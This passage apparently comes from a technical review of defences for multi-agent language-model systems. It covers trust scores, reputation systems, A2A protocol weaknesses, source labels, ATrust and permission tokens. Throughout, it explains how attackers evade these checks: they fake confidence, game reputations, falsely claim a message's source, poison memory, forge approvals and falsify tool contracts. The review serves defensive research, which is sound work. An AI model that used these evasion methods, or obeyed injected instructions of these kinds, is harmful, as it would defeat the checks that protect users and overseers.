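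The method builds on earlier findings that uncertain answers are more often wrong. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each signal separates attackers from honest agents in the first round, before any pruning (higher is better). Under the obvious attack, the vectors scored 0.94 and confidence scored 0.91. Under the subtle attacks, the vectors fell to 0.60, but confidence fell only to 0.83. Both signals weaken in later rounds, for reasons given in the section on networks.

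The attacks in this study target the graph detectors G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN by limiting the signal they use, the distance between the attacker's vectors and honest ones. The confidence-based defence's 52.7% shows that confidence adds information the vectors lack. Because no attack targeted the confidence score, the result does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who tries to appear confident.

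The defence takes the probabilities from the model that wrote the message. In the test, the attackers were models with hostile instructions inside a system that the defender ran. An attacker who controls a compromised agent's software might evade the defence easily, by reporting false probabilities or sending text that no model generated. An agent from another organisation may not supply probabilities at all, since A2A does not give the receiver access to the remote model.

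Confidence may also be a poor guide when the attacker controls outside content. A researcher agent that copies a false bank account number from a website has no reason to be uncertain about the digits. It would probably be less certain if it had to recall the supplier's real account number from memory.

### Trust scores from attention patterns

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses signals from inside a model that reads the message, not the one that wrote it. When a language model processes text, its attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. The method runs every message through Llama-3.1-8B, together with the task and the earlier messages. For each of the model's 32 head positions, it measures the attention that the message receives, averaged over the layers, which gives 32 numbers per message.

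Six small classifiers then estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. He and colleagues trained them on a dataset of more than 20,000 messages, in which each untrustworthy message had exactly one of these faults. The system drops the message if any classifier's score exceeds its threshold.

The classifier for factual errors is the weakest. At its threshold, it caught 91% of false messages in the dataset but also flagged 33% of the other messages. When its score falls in an uncertain range, the system has another model check the claim with Google Search. A public search may settle a question about physics, but it can't confirm the amount on a private invoice.

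In tests with four or six agents, the system detected 77% to 90% of malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of messages on tasks that the agents solved correctly. GPT-4o detected only 50% to 68% when asked to rate the messages directly. A score based on perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, detected 43% to 65%. Perplexity can be calculated from the text alone, so it could be used when the sender's probabilities are unavailable, but these results suggest it is a weak substitute.

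Most of the reported attack success rates need adjusting before they can be used to judge security. For three of the four attacks, He and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the agents would have made anyway. Under one of these attacks on physics questions, the success rate was 68.3% without the trust system and 47.9% with it. When there was no attack, the agents were wrong 39.6% of the time without the system and 42.6% with it. The attack added about 29 percentage points of errors without the system and only about five with it, a much larger proportional drop than in the raw rate.

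The system still detected more than 75% of malicious messages when the attacker controlled three of four agents. Its attention score does not depend on most agents being honest, whereas a graph detector that looks for the agent that differs from the rest would have been at a disadvantage.

### Whether the attacker can see the scores

All of these attacks existed before the trust system. He and colleagues discuss an attacker who revises messages in response to the trust scores, but they call this unrealistic because the scores stay inside the multi-agent system. They did not test such an attack, yet they conclude that the system is robust to adaptive attacks.

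The paper's argument holds for the running system, which need not show its scores to anyone, but an attacker can practise on a copy. The model that supplies the attention patterns has public weights, the paper links to the code and training data, and its appendix lists the thresholds. Even when the agents ran on GPT-4o, the scores came from Llama-3.1-8B, so the attacker would not need access to the agents' model. The copy's scores would differ somewhat if the attacker did not know the exact task and earlier messages. A company could increase the difference by training the classifiers on private data.

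A compromised agent also gets some feedback from the real system through other agents' replies. Hiding the design may offer only limited protection, since Nasr and colleagues' search program broke a different kind of defence in most scenarios without being told how it worked. The detection rates of 77% to 90% therefore apply only to static attacks.

### Records of past messages

Trust can also depend on an agent's past behavior, as in AEP. In work by He and colleagues, the system records every agent's trust scores and removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged. This rule caught every malicious agent in their tests and removed no honest one. In one test, it reduced the success rate of an attack that made the agents refuse their tasks from 90.3% to 1.8%. Dropping only individual messages reduced it to 20.8%.

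These attackers misbehaved all the time. He and colleagues claim that the records would also expose an agent that behaves well at first and then attacks only in short bursts, but this is doubtful under their rule. Suppose an agent sends one message per query and attacks in half of its queries. If the system flags 84% of malicious and 7% of honest messages, it flags about 46% of this agent's messages (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.07). That is well below the 80% limit, so the agent could remain in the group indefinitely. The message check would still stop most of its attacks, but the record would add almost no protection.

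A lower limit would catch more of these agents. With an average false positive rate of 7%, honest agents would rarely exceed a limit of 40% if the errors are independent. But an agent that gets unusual tasks may trigger false alarms repeatedly, and its record would count the same detector error many times.

### Reputation carried from one skill to another

A company choosing an outside agent may have plenty of evidence about its work on one kind of task and none about another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, a study from June 2026, examine what happens when a reputation system fills the gap with results from related skills. They estimate an agent's ability at skill k as

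estimate = Σ W × n × o / Σ W × n,

where n is the number of tasks the agent has done in a skill and o is its average result there. The weight W is 1 for skill k itself and a smaller number β for related skills. The sums run over all skills.

Suppose β = 0.1 and an honest agent has averaged 0.6 on ten phone tasks and 0.9 on 20 note-taking tasks. Borrowing evidence from the note-taking tasks raises its estimate for phone tasks from 0.6 to (10 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (10 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.65. In simulations with very different agents and only one task per skill, borrowing reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107.

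Suppose an attacker has done one easy note-taking task perfectly and no phone tasks. Its estimated phone skill is (0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1. The small weight cancels out, so one success in an easy skill gives the attacker a perfect score in a skill it has never shown. Lowering β doesn't help unless it becomes zero, and limiting the number of easy tasks doesn't help either.

Xia and Wang tested this attack on published results from 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone apps, without running any agents themselves. They measured regret, the gap in true ability between the best agent and the chosen one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the attacker, the system chose the best agent for each skill, so regret was 0. After the attacker's single success in note-taking, regret rose to 0.94. Estimating β from the data did not help, because honest agents' results in the two skills were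 closely related. Capping the borrowed evidence also failed.

The defence that worked was an evidence requirement that stops an agent with no direct results in a skill from borrowing evidence from other skills. This brought the attacker's regret back to 0 and did not affect the ranking of honest agents, all of whom had direct results.

An attacker can meet the requirement by attempting one phone task and failing it. The failure then counts against the attacker, who needed 64 note-taking successes in the test to win the phone tasks again. The estimate at that point is 6.4/7.4, or about 0.86. Attackers with two or more failures did not succeed within 64 tasks, but by the same formula, 128 successes would offset two failures. The requirement therefore raises the effort of an attack from almost nothing to dozens of easy tasks, which may still be little effort for software.

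A company could ask for more than one direct result, but this would give new honest agents fewer chances. Xia and Wang do not claim that their method resists an attacker who registers many identities, and they cite a proof that no reputation system in a broad class can rule out such attacks.

The method also assumes that a program can check whether each task succeeded. A payment to the right account is easy to check, but the truth of a researcher's report often isn't. If other agents have to rate the report instead, a compromised agent can give false ratings.

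Even a perfectly accurate record shows an agent's ability but not its intent. The evidence requirement does not stop the attacker in Singh's analysis who waits for approval before attacking, because all of its evidence is genuine.

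## Source labels and identity checks

An agent's record is only useful if the receiver can tell which agent it is dealing with. Identity checks can establish that, but the receiver must separately determine whether anyone altered the message on the way and whether to obey it.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets the receiver answer the first two questions. The sender's software computes a short code from the message using a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits both the key and the message. If an interceptor changes one digit of the bank account number, the check fails. The receiver must also know that the public key belongs to the sender, which is why the receiver needs the trust anchor described earlier.

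The check passes both a deceived researcher's report and a message that a compromised agent signs with its own key, because it does not test whether the account number was right when the sender signed it.

A valid signature also doesn't give the sender any authority. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, use the example of a $100 expense claim. One agent may deliver an approval that only another has the right to sign, while a third requests the payment. If the company requires two of three named signers, one compromised signer cannot produce a valid approval. Two can, even for a false claim. (The next section covers signed approvals that a program checks before it acts.)

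Authority can also depend on what the user asked for. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe. The recipe's author has no authority over the agent, but the user's request authorises the steps within its scope. If the agent could never follow instructions in outside content, it could not do this task.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how models react to information about a sender. Each task had one version in which a claim was true and one in which it was false, but the model saw the same text in both, so the test measured how far it relied on the claim. In the false versions, when the text presented an authenticated sender with delegated authority, the rate of choosing the protected action, such as a payment, rose by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 to 38 points for Nemotron 3 Super.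 Both models' rates rose by similar amounts in the true versions.

A second test presented a verified identity without the delegated authority. With or without this information, Claude never chose the protected action in the false version, and Llama 4 Maverick chose it 98.3% of the time. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to 0%, but its rate in the true version fell by a similar amount, so it had only become more reluctant to act. Information unrelated to authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, which suggests that almost any added text could change its behaviour. A company can't assume that telling a model "this sender is verified" will make it more careful.

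### Eleven weaknesses in the A2A specification

In *A2ABREAK* (September 2026), Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues looked for attacks that remain possible when all parties follow the A2A specification exactly and use every optional safeguard, including signed agent cards. The attacker is an authenticated client, server or intermediary that sends only valid messages, so identity checks alone would not stop it.

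The researchers first used language models to break the specification into 929 statements. Of these, 283 described states or transitions between states, such as a task going from "working" to "completed". They used these to build a finite-state machine, a map of the states an interaction can be in and the events that move it between them. The final map has 37 states and 76 transitions and covers six stages, from discovering an agent to ending a task. A language model then searched the map for missing protections, such as a sensitive step that requires no authorisation.

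Five searches produced 17 candidate vulnerabilities, and a verification step rejected one. Three of the authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. Leaving out the duplicate, 11 of 15 candidates were correct, a precision of 73.3%.

Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the method found. With a precision of 73.3%, this score implies a recall of 100%. Recall therefore seems to have been calculated only over vulnerabilities that the method itself proposed, and the specification may contain others.

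The table groups the 11 weaknesses by the protection that is missing.

| Missing protection | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Proof of identity or ability | Unverified skill claims; gaps in how clients decide which card-signing keys to trust; loss of the original requester's identity when agents delegate |
| Limits on access | Conversations without an owner; updates that continue after access ends; permissions that widen during a task; conflicts between simultaneous requests |
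| Checks on data and addresses | Output delivered in pieces without an integrity check; unverified addresses for notifications |
| A way out of a stalled task | Circular delegation; no time limit on interrupted tasks |

Identity can be lost even when authentication works at every step. Suppose the supervisor in the invoice example sends a task to a payment company's agent, which passes part of it to a bank's agent. Each agent authenticates its immediate caller. The bank's agent can therefore verify that the call came from the payment company, but A2A gives it no way to verify who made the original request.

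Conversations have a similar gap. The specification ties each task to the client that created it but sets no owner for the conversation the task belongs to. Information from one authenticated client can therefore influence or appear in the answers another client receives.

Lotfi and colleagues built formal models of these two weaknesses and of the unverified skill claims. In each model, the problem could occur despite A2A's existing protections and disappeared once they added their proposed fix. They did not attack running systems, so the study includes no success rates. They reported the two weaknesses to the protocol's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

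A card signature does not verify skill claims, so the proposed fix is to have a trusted third party vouch for them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), card signing was still optional in the specification on 2 November 2026.

A client can also inspect a card before contacting the agent. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains, found 310 public agent cards, and tested a validator on manipulated versions of real cards. With the best of nine language models as the judge, the validator caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. The test covered known kinds of manipulation that the researchers inserted themselves. Because the validator checks only the card, it could miss a modest false claim about an agent's skills that reads just like a true one.

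### Labels in three agent programs

A2A puts the sender's identity in the web request that delivers a message, not in the message itself, so the receiving model gets the identity only if the agent program adds a source label.

Han's 900-run study, described in the section on counting, compared three agent programs that differ in how they label messages from other agents. Hermes warned the model that the message was untrusted and came from a remote agent, and told it not to follow embedded instructions or reveal secrets. OpenClaw noted only that the message had arrived over A2A. Claude Code has no native A2A support, so Han had to give it an A2A connection, and its messages arrived without a label.

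Each of the three programs ran the same five Chinese models and faced 300 attacks. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate for runs in which the model did not refuse at the start.

| Program | Label | Model refused | Attack succeeded | Succeeded if the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Warns of an untrusted sender | 69.3% | 12.0% | 39% |
| OpenClaw | Names the channel | 35.0% | 24.0% | 37% |
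| Claude Code | None | 46.0% | 45.0% | 83% |

OpenClaw's refusal rates don't support the conclusion, suggested by the attack success rates, that even a weak label helps. Its models refused less often than the same models did in Claude Code, which had no label. OpenClaw's attack success rate was lower only because its own rules blocked many of the attacks after the model began to comply. Its label may even have been counterproductive, because it listed the sender as "user" and described the message as a user request.

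Hermes and OpenClaw prevented harm about equally well once the model had started on the attack. Hermes did better overall because its models refused about twice as often, as one would expect from a warning. But the programs also differ in their standing instructions, tools and permission rules, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference the label caused.

Each program authenticated incoming requests, and the attacker had valid credentials, so all 243 successful attacks passed an identity check.

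### Changing one label at a time

Han varied the labels in an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component at a time to isolate its effect. The experiment used one program, Hermes, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and one version of the attack. The table shows the results with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Channel | Condition | Successful attacks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A message | Warning label | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
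| A2A message | Neutral label | 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| Tool description | No label | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| Tool description | Warning label | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| Memory | Record of a successful attack, no label | 7 of 20 | 18% to 57% |
| Memory | Same record, warning label | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |

Each pair used the same program, model and attack, and only the label changed. The intervals within each pair do not overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The A2A result is strong evidence that the wording of Hermes's label mattered in this case.

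It is harder to tell which part of the wording mattered, because Han replaced the A2A label with one that called the message routine. The new label dropped the warning and the ban on following embedded instructions, and the word "routine" may have made the model more likely to comply. With no A2A label at all, the attack success rate could be higher or lower than 60%.

The size of the effect may not be typical either. Han chose this model and attack because they produced the largest differences between the three programs. The attack had succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs on the other two programs and never on Hermes. The 20 runs in each condition repeated the same attack, so the intervals measure only how much the model's response varies in this one case.

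The memory test shows how a label on one channel can fail when false information enters through another. With clean memory, the model refused all 20 attacks. After Han added a record of an earlier successful attack to the memory, seven succeeded, apparently with the warning on the A2A message still in place. Adding a second warning to the memory reduced that to zero.

### False sources and past experience

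Han's follow-up study tested labels on all three programs. Strong labels, which warned the model about the source, cut the share of runs in which the model started on the harmful part of the task by 56 to 61 percentage points compared with no label. Weak labels produced a quarter to a half of that reduction. Han also alternated the conditions on a single day, in case changes in the models between tests explained the difference, and the unlabelled runs were again the worst.

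In some runs of the follow-up, the attacker also tried to interfere with the label by falsely claiming that the message came from the local user. Strong labels still helped overall, but less, and the effect differed between programs. Han measured the loss using the odds that the model starts on the harmful part, which are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't. The false claim weakened the strong label's effect on these odds by a factor of 2.10 (p = 0.022). For example, a label that would otherwise cut the odds to a tenth would cut them only to about a fifth.

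A false claim about a message's source can work because the label and the message reach the model as one run of text. A signature check outside the model would keep the two separate, but the model can use the result only if it also enters the context as text. The program that adds the labels could remove passages that imitate them, but an attacker can make the same claim in ordinary words.

Memory had a larger effect than any change to the label. Records of past success made the model more likely to start on the harmful part, and records of failure made it less likely. When the memory contained both, the results in most combinations were close to those without memory. If an agent stores a successful attack as a success, the attacker's next attempt may therefore be easier.

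None of these attackers revised a message after seeing how the model responded to a label. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always got past Spotlighting, a related method that marks untrusted text in the prompt. Han's labels are set for each channel and contain explicit warnings, so they may resist adaptive attacks better. But they also rely on the model to follow them, and the low rates in the ablations don't show that it would keep doing so under a persistent attack.

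### Labels that software enforces

A program can also track sources itself, without relying on the model to read a label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. Each step of the program passes the labels on, so a result computed from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. The paper includes a machine-checked proof of noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the results the program treats as trusted.

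In the invoice example, such a program could keep a record that the bank account number came from a website, even after two agents had rewritten the report. The guarantee would not make the number correct. The company would also still have the problem described in the first section, because nearly everything the researcher writes would count as untrusted.

*PCM* (2026) proposes a message format in which the receiving software verifies each part of a message before the model sees it and drops the parts that fail. The software marks the remaining claims either as proven or as something "the sender says". A model could then give more weight to a proven purchase order than to an unsupported statement about a new bank account. The marks are still text, which the model may misjudge, so *PCM* has ordinary code check what the sender is allowed to request.

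### Deciding what to rely on during a task

A fixed label applies equally to everything from one source. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, November 2026) proposes a guardrail that instead decides, as an agent's task progresses, which pieces of outside information the agent may rely on. It protects agents against instructions hidden in content such as emails, web pages and documents, but the tests did not involve messages between agents.

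At the start of a task, ATrust treats only the user's request as trusted. Each time a tool returns text, a small language model splits it into passages and marks each as related or unrelated to the task. For example, if the user asks the agent to log in to a website, an email containing the verification code is related. Advertisements and injected instructions should count as unrelated, so the small model does not have to determine whether a passage is malicious. ATrust condenses the related passages and adds them to the trusted information, which it uses to judge the next text.

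Zhang and Lu tested ATrust on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attacks in which outside content often includes instructions the agent needs to follow. In the results in the table, the agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.19% | 37.02% | 45.00% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
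| PIGuard | 1.33% | 3.26% | 16.67% |
| AuthGraph | 2% | 31% | 37% |
| ATrust | 3.61% | 46.20% | 43.33% |

The three other defences in the table let through fewer attacks than ATrust, but their agents completed fewer tasks. CaMeL, which derives its security rules mainly from the user's request, stopped every attack, but its agent completed no tasks. With ATrust, the agent completed more tasks under attack than it did without a defence, probably because the injected instructions no longer diverted it from the task. With Kimi K2.5, a model from 2026, ATrust also reduced the attack success rate from 11.65% to 1.30% and raised task completion under attack from 54.17% to 70.50%.

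Updating the trusted information also improved security. When the small model judged every passage against the user's request alone, the attack success rate was 14.04%. Training had a larger effect: Zhang and Lu had trained the small model on 1,030 examples, and the rate rose to 35.06% when they replaced it with Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model without that training.

ATrust checks whether a passage is relevant, so it can accept one that is highly relevant but false. In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, the agent needs the amount of an electricity bill, and ATrust keeps the amount while removing an injected request for bank details. If an attacker had changed the amount instead, ATrust would probably have kept the false amount. It could likewise accept a false bank account on a supplier's website. It would then check later text against information that includes the false account, so the correct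 account might look out of place.

### Two attacks aimed at ATrust

Zhang and Lu also tested two attacks designed to get past ATrust, both on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. One used PAIR, an automated method in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack. It raised the attack success rate from 3.61% to 8.26% and reduced task completion from 46.20% to 38.94%. The other added one fixed sentence to each injection to vouch for the content. Its attack success rate was 12.11%, with task completion at 38.35%.

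Both success rates are far below the 50.19% for ordinary attacks on an undefended agent, but the fixed sentence more than tripled the number of successful attacks on ATrust. Its writer knew how the guardrail worked but did not revise the sentence after seeing the results, so this was a very limited form of adaptation.

PAIR did worse than one simple sentence, although an automated search should be able to find something at least as effective. This suggests that the search was far from the strongest possible attack. Zhang and Lu do not state how many attempts it had, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search program could query its target up to 800 times per scenario. An attacker who started with the fixed sentence and revised it could probably exceed 12.11%, but no known test has measured by how much.

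## Permission checks before an action

A permission check applies fixed rules to the action an agent proposes, whereas a source label leaves the final decision to a model. The rules apply regardless of how the messages that led to the proposal were worded, so a more persuasive message does not help an attacker, who has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

### From a proposed payment to a decision

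*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) illustrates its permission check with an invoice payment. The executor's model proposes the payment and states its purpose, such as paying a bill. The software checks that the policy permits the payment tool for this purpose and that the agent has taken the required earlier steps, such as looking up the balance. It also checks that the agent holds no other permission that the policy forbids in combination with this one. If every condition holds, the software issues a signed token, a digital pass that names the agent, the action and the resource. In the published example for a bank, the token expires after 30 seconds or one payment. A second program verifies the token and forwards the payment to the tool. If any condition fails, the agent receives a refusal with the reason.

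The model supplies the stated purpose, so a compromised executor can state an acceptable one. The check on the recipient is harder to get around. The policy marks the recipient as a protected value, and the software refuses the payment if that value came only from untrusted content, such as a web page. The software compares the values themselves, so it should still recognise an account number from the supplier's website after two agents have rewritten the report around it. Even the correct account would fail this check unless it also appeared in a trusted source, such as the user's request or the company's own supplier list.

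When a supervisor passes a permission to a worker, the permission can only shrink. If the supervisor's token allows b actions until time e and d further steps of delegation, the worker's token must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

and the action and the resource must stay the same. A supervisor that may make two payments in the next 30 seconds can let the executor make one in the next ten, but it can't let the executor make three. In controlled tests, the software rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or to use it in an unrelated session.

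Each refusal also lowers an agent's trust score, which starts at 0.8. A refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal action closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. Three refusals in a row reduce the score to 0.27, and the software then blocks the agent completely. This stops an attacker who sends dozens of attempts in quick succession, but it can also punish an honest agent for one mistake. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so by these formulas, one refusal would prevent the executor from paying anyone until it had completed about 79 normal actions.

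Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. The last column of the table shows how much the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without checks | With checks | Loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
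| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Both models ran under the same rules, but some attacks succeeded with GPT-4o. In some of these, the attacker only wanted the agent to write specific text, which requires no tool. The others exploited gaps in the policy, such as a value that it did not protect. The zeros for GPT-5.4 are therefore probably partly due to the model, which did not propose the calls that the policy would have allowed.

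The attacks were fixed, and Suresh and Gao ran each condition once. They wrote the rules before the tests and did not change them afterwards. For InjecAgent, however, they used the benchmark's own list of which tool each task legitimately needs. A company has no such list for requests nobody has anticipated.

### How exact the rules must be

A rule may name only the permitted tools or also limit how the agent uses them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four levels of strictness. The agents ran on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and worked on 13 tasks. The study tested each level against 156 attacks per model. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's action and how often the attacker's goal was carried out.

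| Rules | Smaller model: proposed | Carried out | Larger model: proposed | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple limits on arguments | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Stricter limits on arguments | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Limits set for each task | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The models proposed the attacker's action about as often with rules as without them. A list of permitted tools stopped relatively few attacks, because many tasks need a tool that the attacker also wants, such as email. The invoice executor has the same problem, since its job requires the payment tool.

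The stricter limits on arguments did no better than the simple ones here because these attacks did not disguise a forbidden address or file name by writing it in an unusual way. Aljumaily and colleagues tested such disguises separately with 33 attack variants. The list of tools would have let through 27 of them, the simple limits 18, the stricter limits six and the task-specific limits one. An adaptive attacker who faces a permission check will look for such errors in the rules and the code, so a tester has to vary the proposed actions as thoroughly as the wording of the messages.

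The 7.7% for the larger model is 12 successful attacks out of 156, all from one of the 13 tasks. In that task, the agent had permission to write a report on a pressure reading, and the attacker wanted the report to contain a false statement. The two successful attacks on the smaller model came from the same task. Tighter limits on file names or addresses would not have stopped these attacks.

The rules also caught mistakes that no attacker had caused. With no rules in place, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of the runs without an attack. The task-specific limits blocked these actions, and the share of legitimate tasks the model completed rose from 50% to 71%.

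### Forged approvals in a four-agent pipeline

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one agent approves another's work, which neither of these benchmarks shows. The system it tested was much like the invoice example. A supervisor, a fixed program without a model, passed each task to a researcher, then to a validator that approved or rejected it, and finally to an executor. The researcher and the validator both ran on Gemma 4. The executor's tools worked on a database of 1,000 real email records, so it was possible to see whether an unsafe action had actually changed anything.

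The test consisted of 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, each run with three random seeds. When the permission checks were on, the executor needed a signed token valid for one task and one use. It also needed approval from a policy, a separate program that judges the proposed action and the data it would touch.

In the first attack, memory poisoning, the attacker controls the validator through the agents' shared memory and makes it issue forged approvals. In the second, the researcher retrieves a document that falsely claims the task already has approval. The validator reads the researcher's summary without learning where the claim came from.

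Safin and colleagues use two rates to separate a failed review from a harmful result:

Judgment Bypass Rate = unsafe tasks under attack in which the validator's review was skipped or bypassed / all unsafe tasks under attack

Unsafe Action Rate = unsafe tasks that the executor carried out / all unsafe tasks.

The first is a bypass rate for the validator alone. The second is close to an attack success rate for the whole system.

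| Attack | Permission checks | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe Action Rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Under memory poisoning, the permission checks stopped every unsafe action, even though the validator had approved all of them. The Unsafe Action Rate alone would not show the validator's failure.

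Safin and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing the validator with a routine that issues approvals without querying the model. The 100% bypass rate follows from this set-up, so it does not measure how easily a real attacker could take over a validator.

The 0% Unsafe Action Rate in the main experiment shows that the executor obeys its policy, but not that the policy can recognise an unsafe action. The policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so it refused exactly the tasks marked unsafe. Safin and colleagues then wrote a second policy that had no access to the labels and listed the permitted actions and the data each may touch. It agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and also produced a rate of 0%, but the same group had written the tasks.

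Repeating the test with three seeds adds little because a fixed policy always gives the same answer to the same proposed action, so the 72 runs provide evidence from only 24 unsafe tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of the unsafe requests a company receives, by the rule of three the policy could still misjudge up to about 12% of such requests. The tasks are not a random sample, and people who write both the tasks and the rules will tend to foresee the same dangers in each.

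The document attack caused no unsafe action even without the checks, so it can't show that the checks help. It did lead the validator to reject about half of the safe tasks along with the unsafe ones, because the validator treated the claim of prior approval as suspicious. The checks cannot have caused the drop from 59.3% to 49.1%, since they can only refuse tasks that the validator has approved. The validator's decisions varied widely between seeds, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

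### What the key and the policy each contributed

The attacker in the memory-poisoning test also held the secret key that signs the tokens. To find out which check had stopped the unsafe actions, Safin and colleagues ran the attack with neither check, with the token alone, with the policy alone, and with both. The token alone gave the same result as no check, and the policy alone gave the same result as both checks. They ran this comparison with only one seed, but the result is credible because an attacker with the key can sign a valid token for any action.

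The tokens use HMAC, in which the same secret both creates and verifies the authentication code, so any program that can verify a token can also forge one. The public-key signatures described in the previous section avoid this weakness, but they also fail if an attacker obtains the sender's private key.

The study did not test an attacker without the key, for whom a signature should be a real obstacle. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) provides some evidence on this case, reporting that an external check rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records it received. Leong describes this as a test of whether the code works correctly, not an estimate of how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

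Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, report a similar result for their own system, which ties each token to the agent that received it. The system accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but it accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present that agent's identity. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### Removing forged approvals before the review

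The permission checks did not help with the safe tasks that the validator wrongly rejected, so Safin and colleagues placed a filter between the researcher and the validator. The filter uses one extra call to the same model to find and delete claims that another agent has already approved the task or that further review is unnecessary. It leaves the rest of the report unchanged. With the filter, the false positive rate fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, and the system completed 92.6% of safe tasks.

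The Judgment Bypass Rate rose from 0% to 4.2%, or three of 72 unsafe tasks. Without the suspicious claim, the validator judged each task on its merits and wrongly approved those three. The permission checks then refused them. They were the only unsafe actions the checks stopped in the document attack, and they would have gone ahead in a system with the filter but no checks.

The injected claim was easy to filter because it was explicit. In a separate test, the filter perfectly separated 60 clean reports from 60 containing the false claim. In the running system, where the researcher had first summarised the document, it removed the claim in 97.2% of cases. Safin and colleagues warn that these figures don't apply to an attacker who adapts. The policy is less exposed to such an attacker because it doesn't take the document as input.

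### False descriptions of tools

Software that applies rules also needs accurate information about the tools it controls. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) examines a gate that hides a dangerous tool from an agent unless the task requires it and the user has authorised it. The gate relies on the tool's contract, which describes what the tool needs, what it does, its risk and the authorisation it requires. An attacker who can change the contract can make the gate reveal the tool without needing to send a deceptive message. A plug-in from an outside developer could contain a false contract, much as an A2A agent card can contain a false claim about an agent's skills.

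The fields that describe what a tool needs and what it does mattered most. When the attacker falsified both, the attack always succeeded. Attacks that changed only the risk rating or only the required authorisation succeeded in 25% of cases on average, because the gate first checks whether the task needs the tool.

Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, rejects contracts without a trusted signature, restores any contract field that differs from a trusted reference copy, and ignores any effect of a tool that is not declared in the contract. The test used a simulated set of 100 tools, eight of them dangerous, and assumed an agent that follows every injected instruction.

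The attacker knew which protections were on and could try every combination of two signature options, a yes-or-no choice for each of the four fields, four ways of introducing a false authorisation through another tool, and two moments for the attack. That makes 2 × 2⁴ × 4 × 2 = 256 combinations for each dangerous tool. With two or fewer of the three protections on, at least one combination succeeded against seven of the eight tools. (The user's task legitimately allowed the eighth.) With all three on, no combination succeeded against any of the seven.

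The search covered all 256 combinations, so the success rate of zero has no sampling error. If the combinations had been a random sample from a much larger set, the rule of three would have allowed a success rate of up to 1.2%. A cleverer attacker with the same choices can't do better, because the search tried every combination. The search also found an error in an earlier version of ContractGuard, which had not compared all the important fields with the reference copy.

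The proof covers only attackers limited to these choices, and it depends on the reference copy being correct. ContractGuard overwrites every altered field with the trusted value from that copy, so changes to those fields have no effect. If an attacker alters the copy, ContractGuard restores the attacker's values instead, and Iyer and Babu say that it then provides no defence.

The third protection acts only after a tool has run, so it can stop an undeclared effect from unlocking further tools but can't reverse a payment the tool has already made. The gate also checks each tool separately, so it may miss harm caused by combining several tools that are safe on their own.

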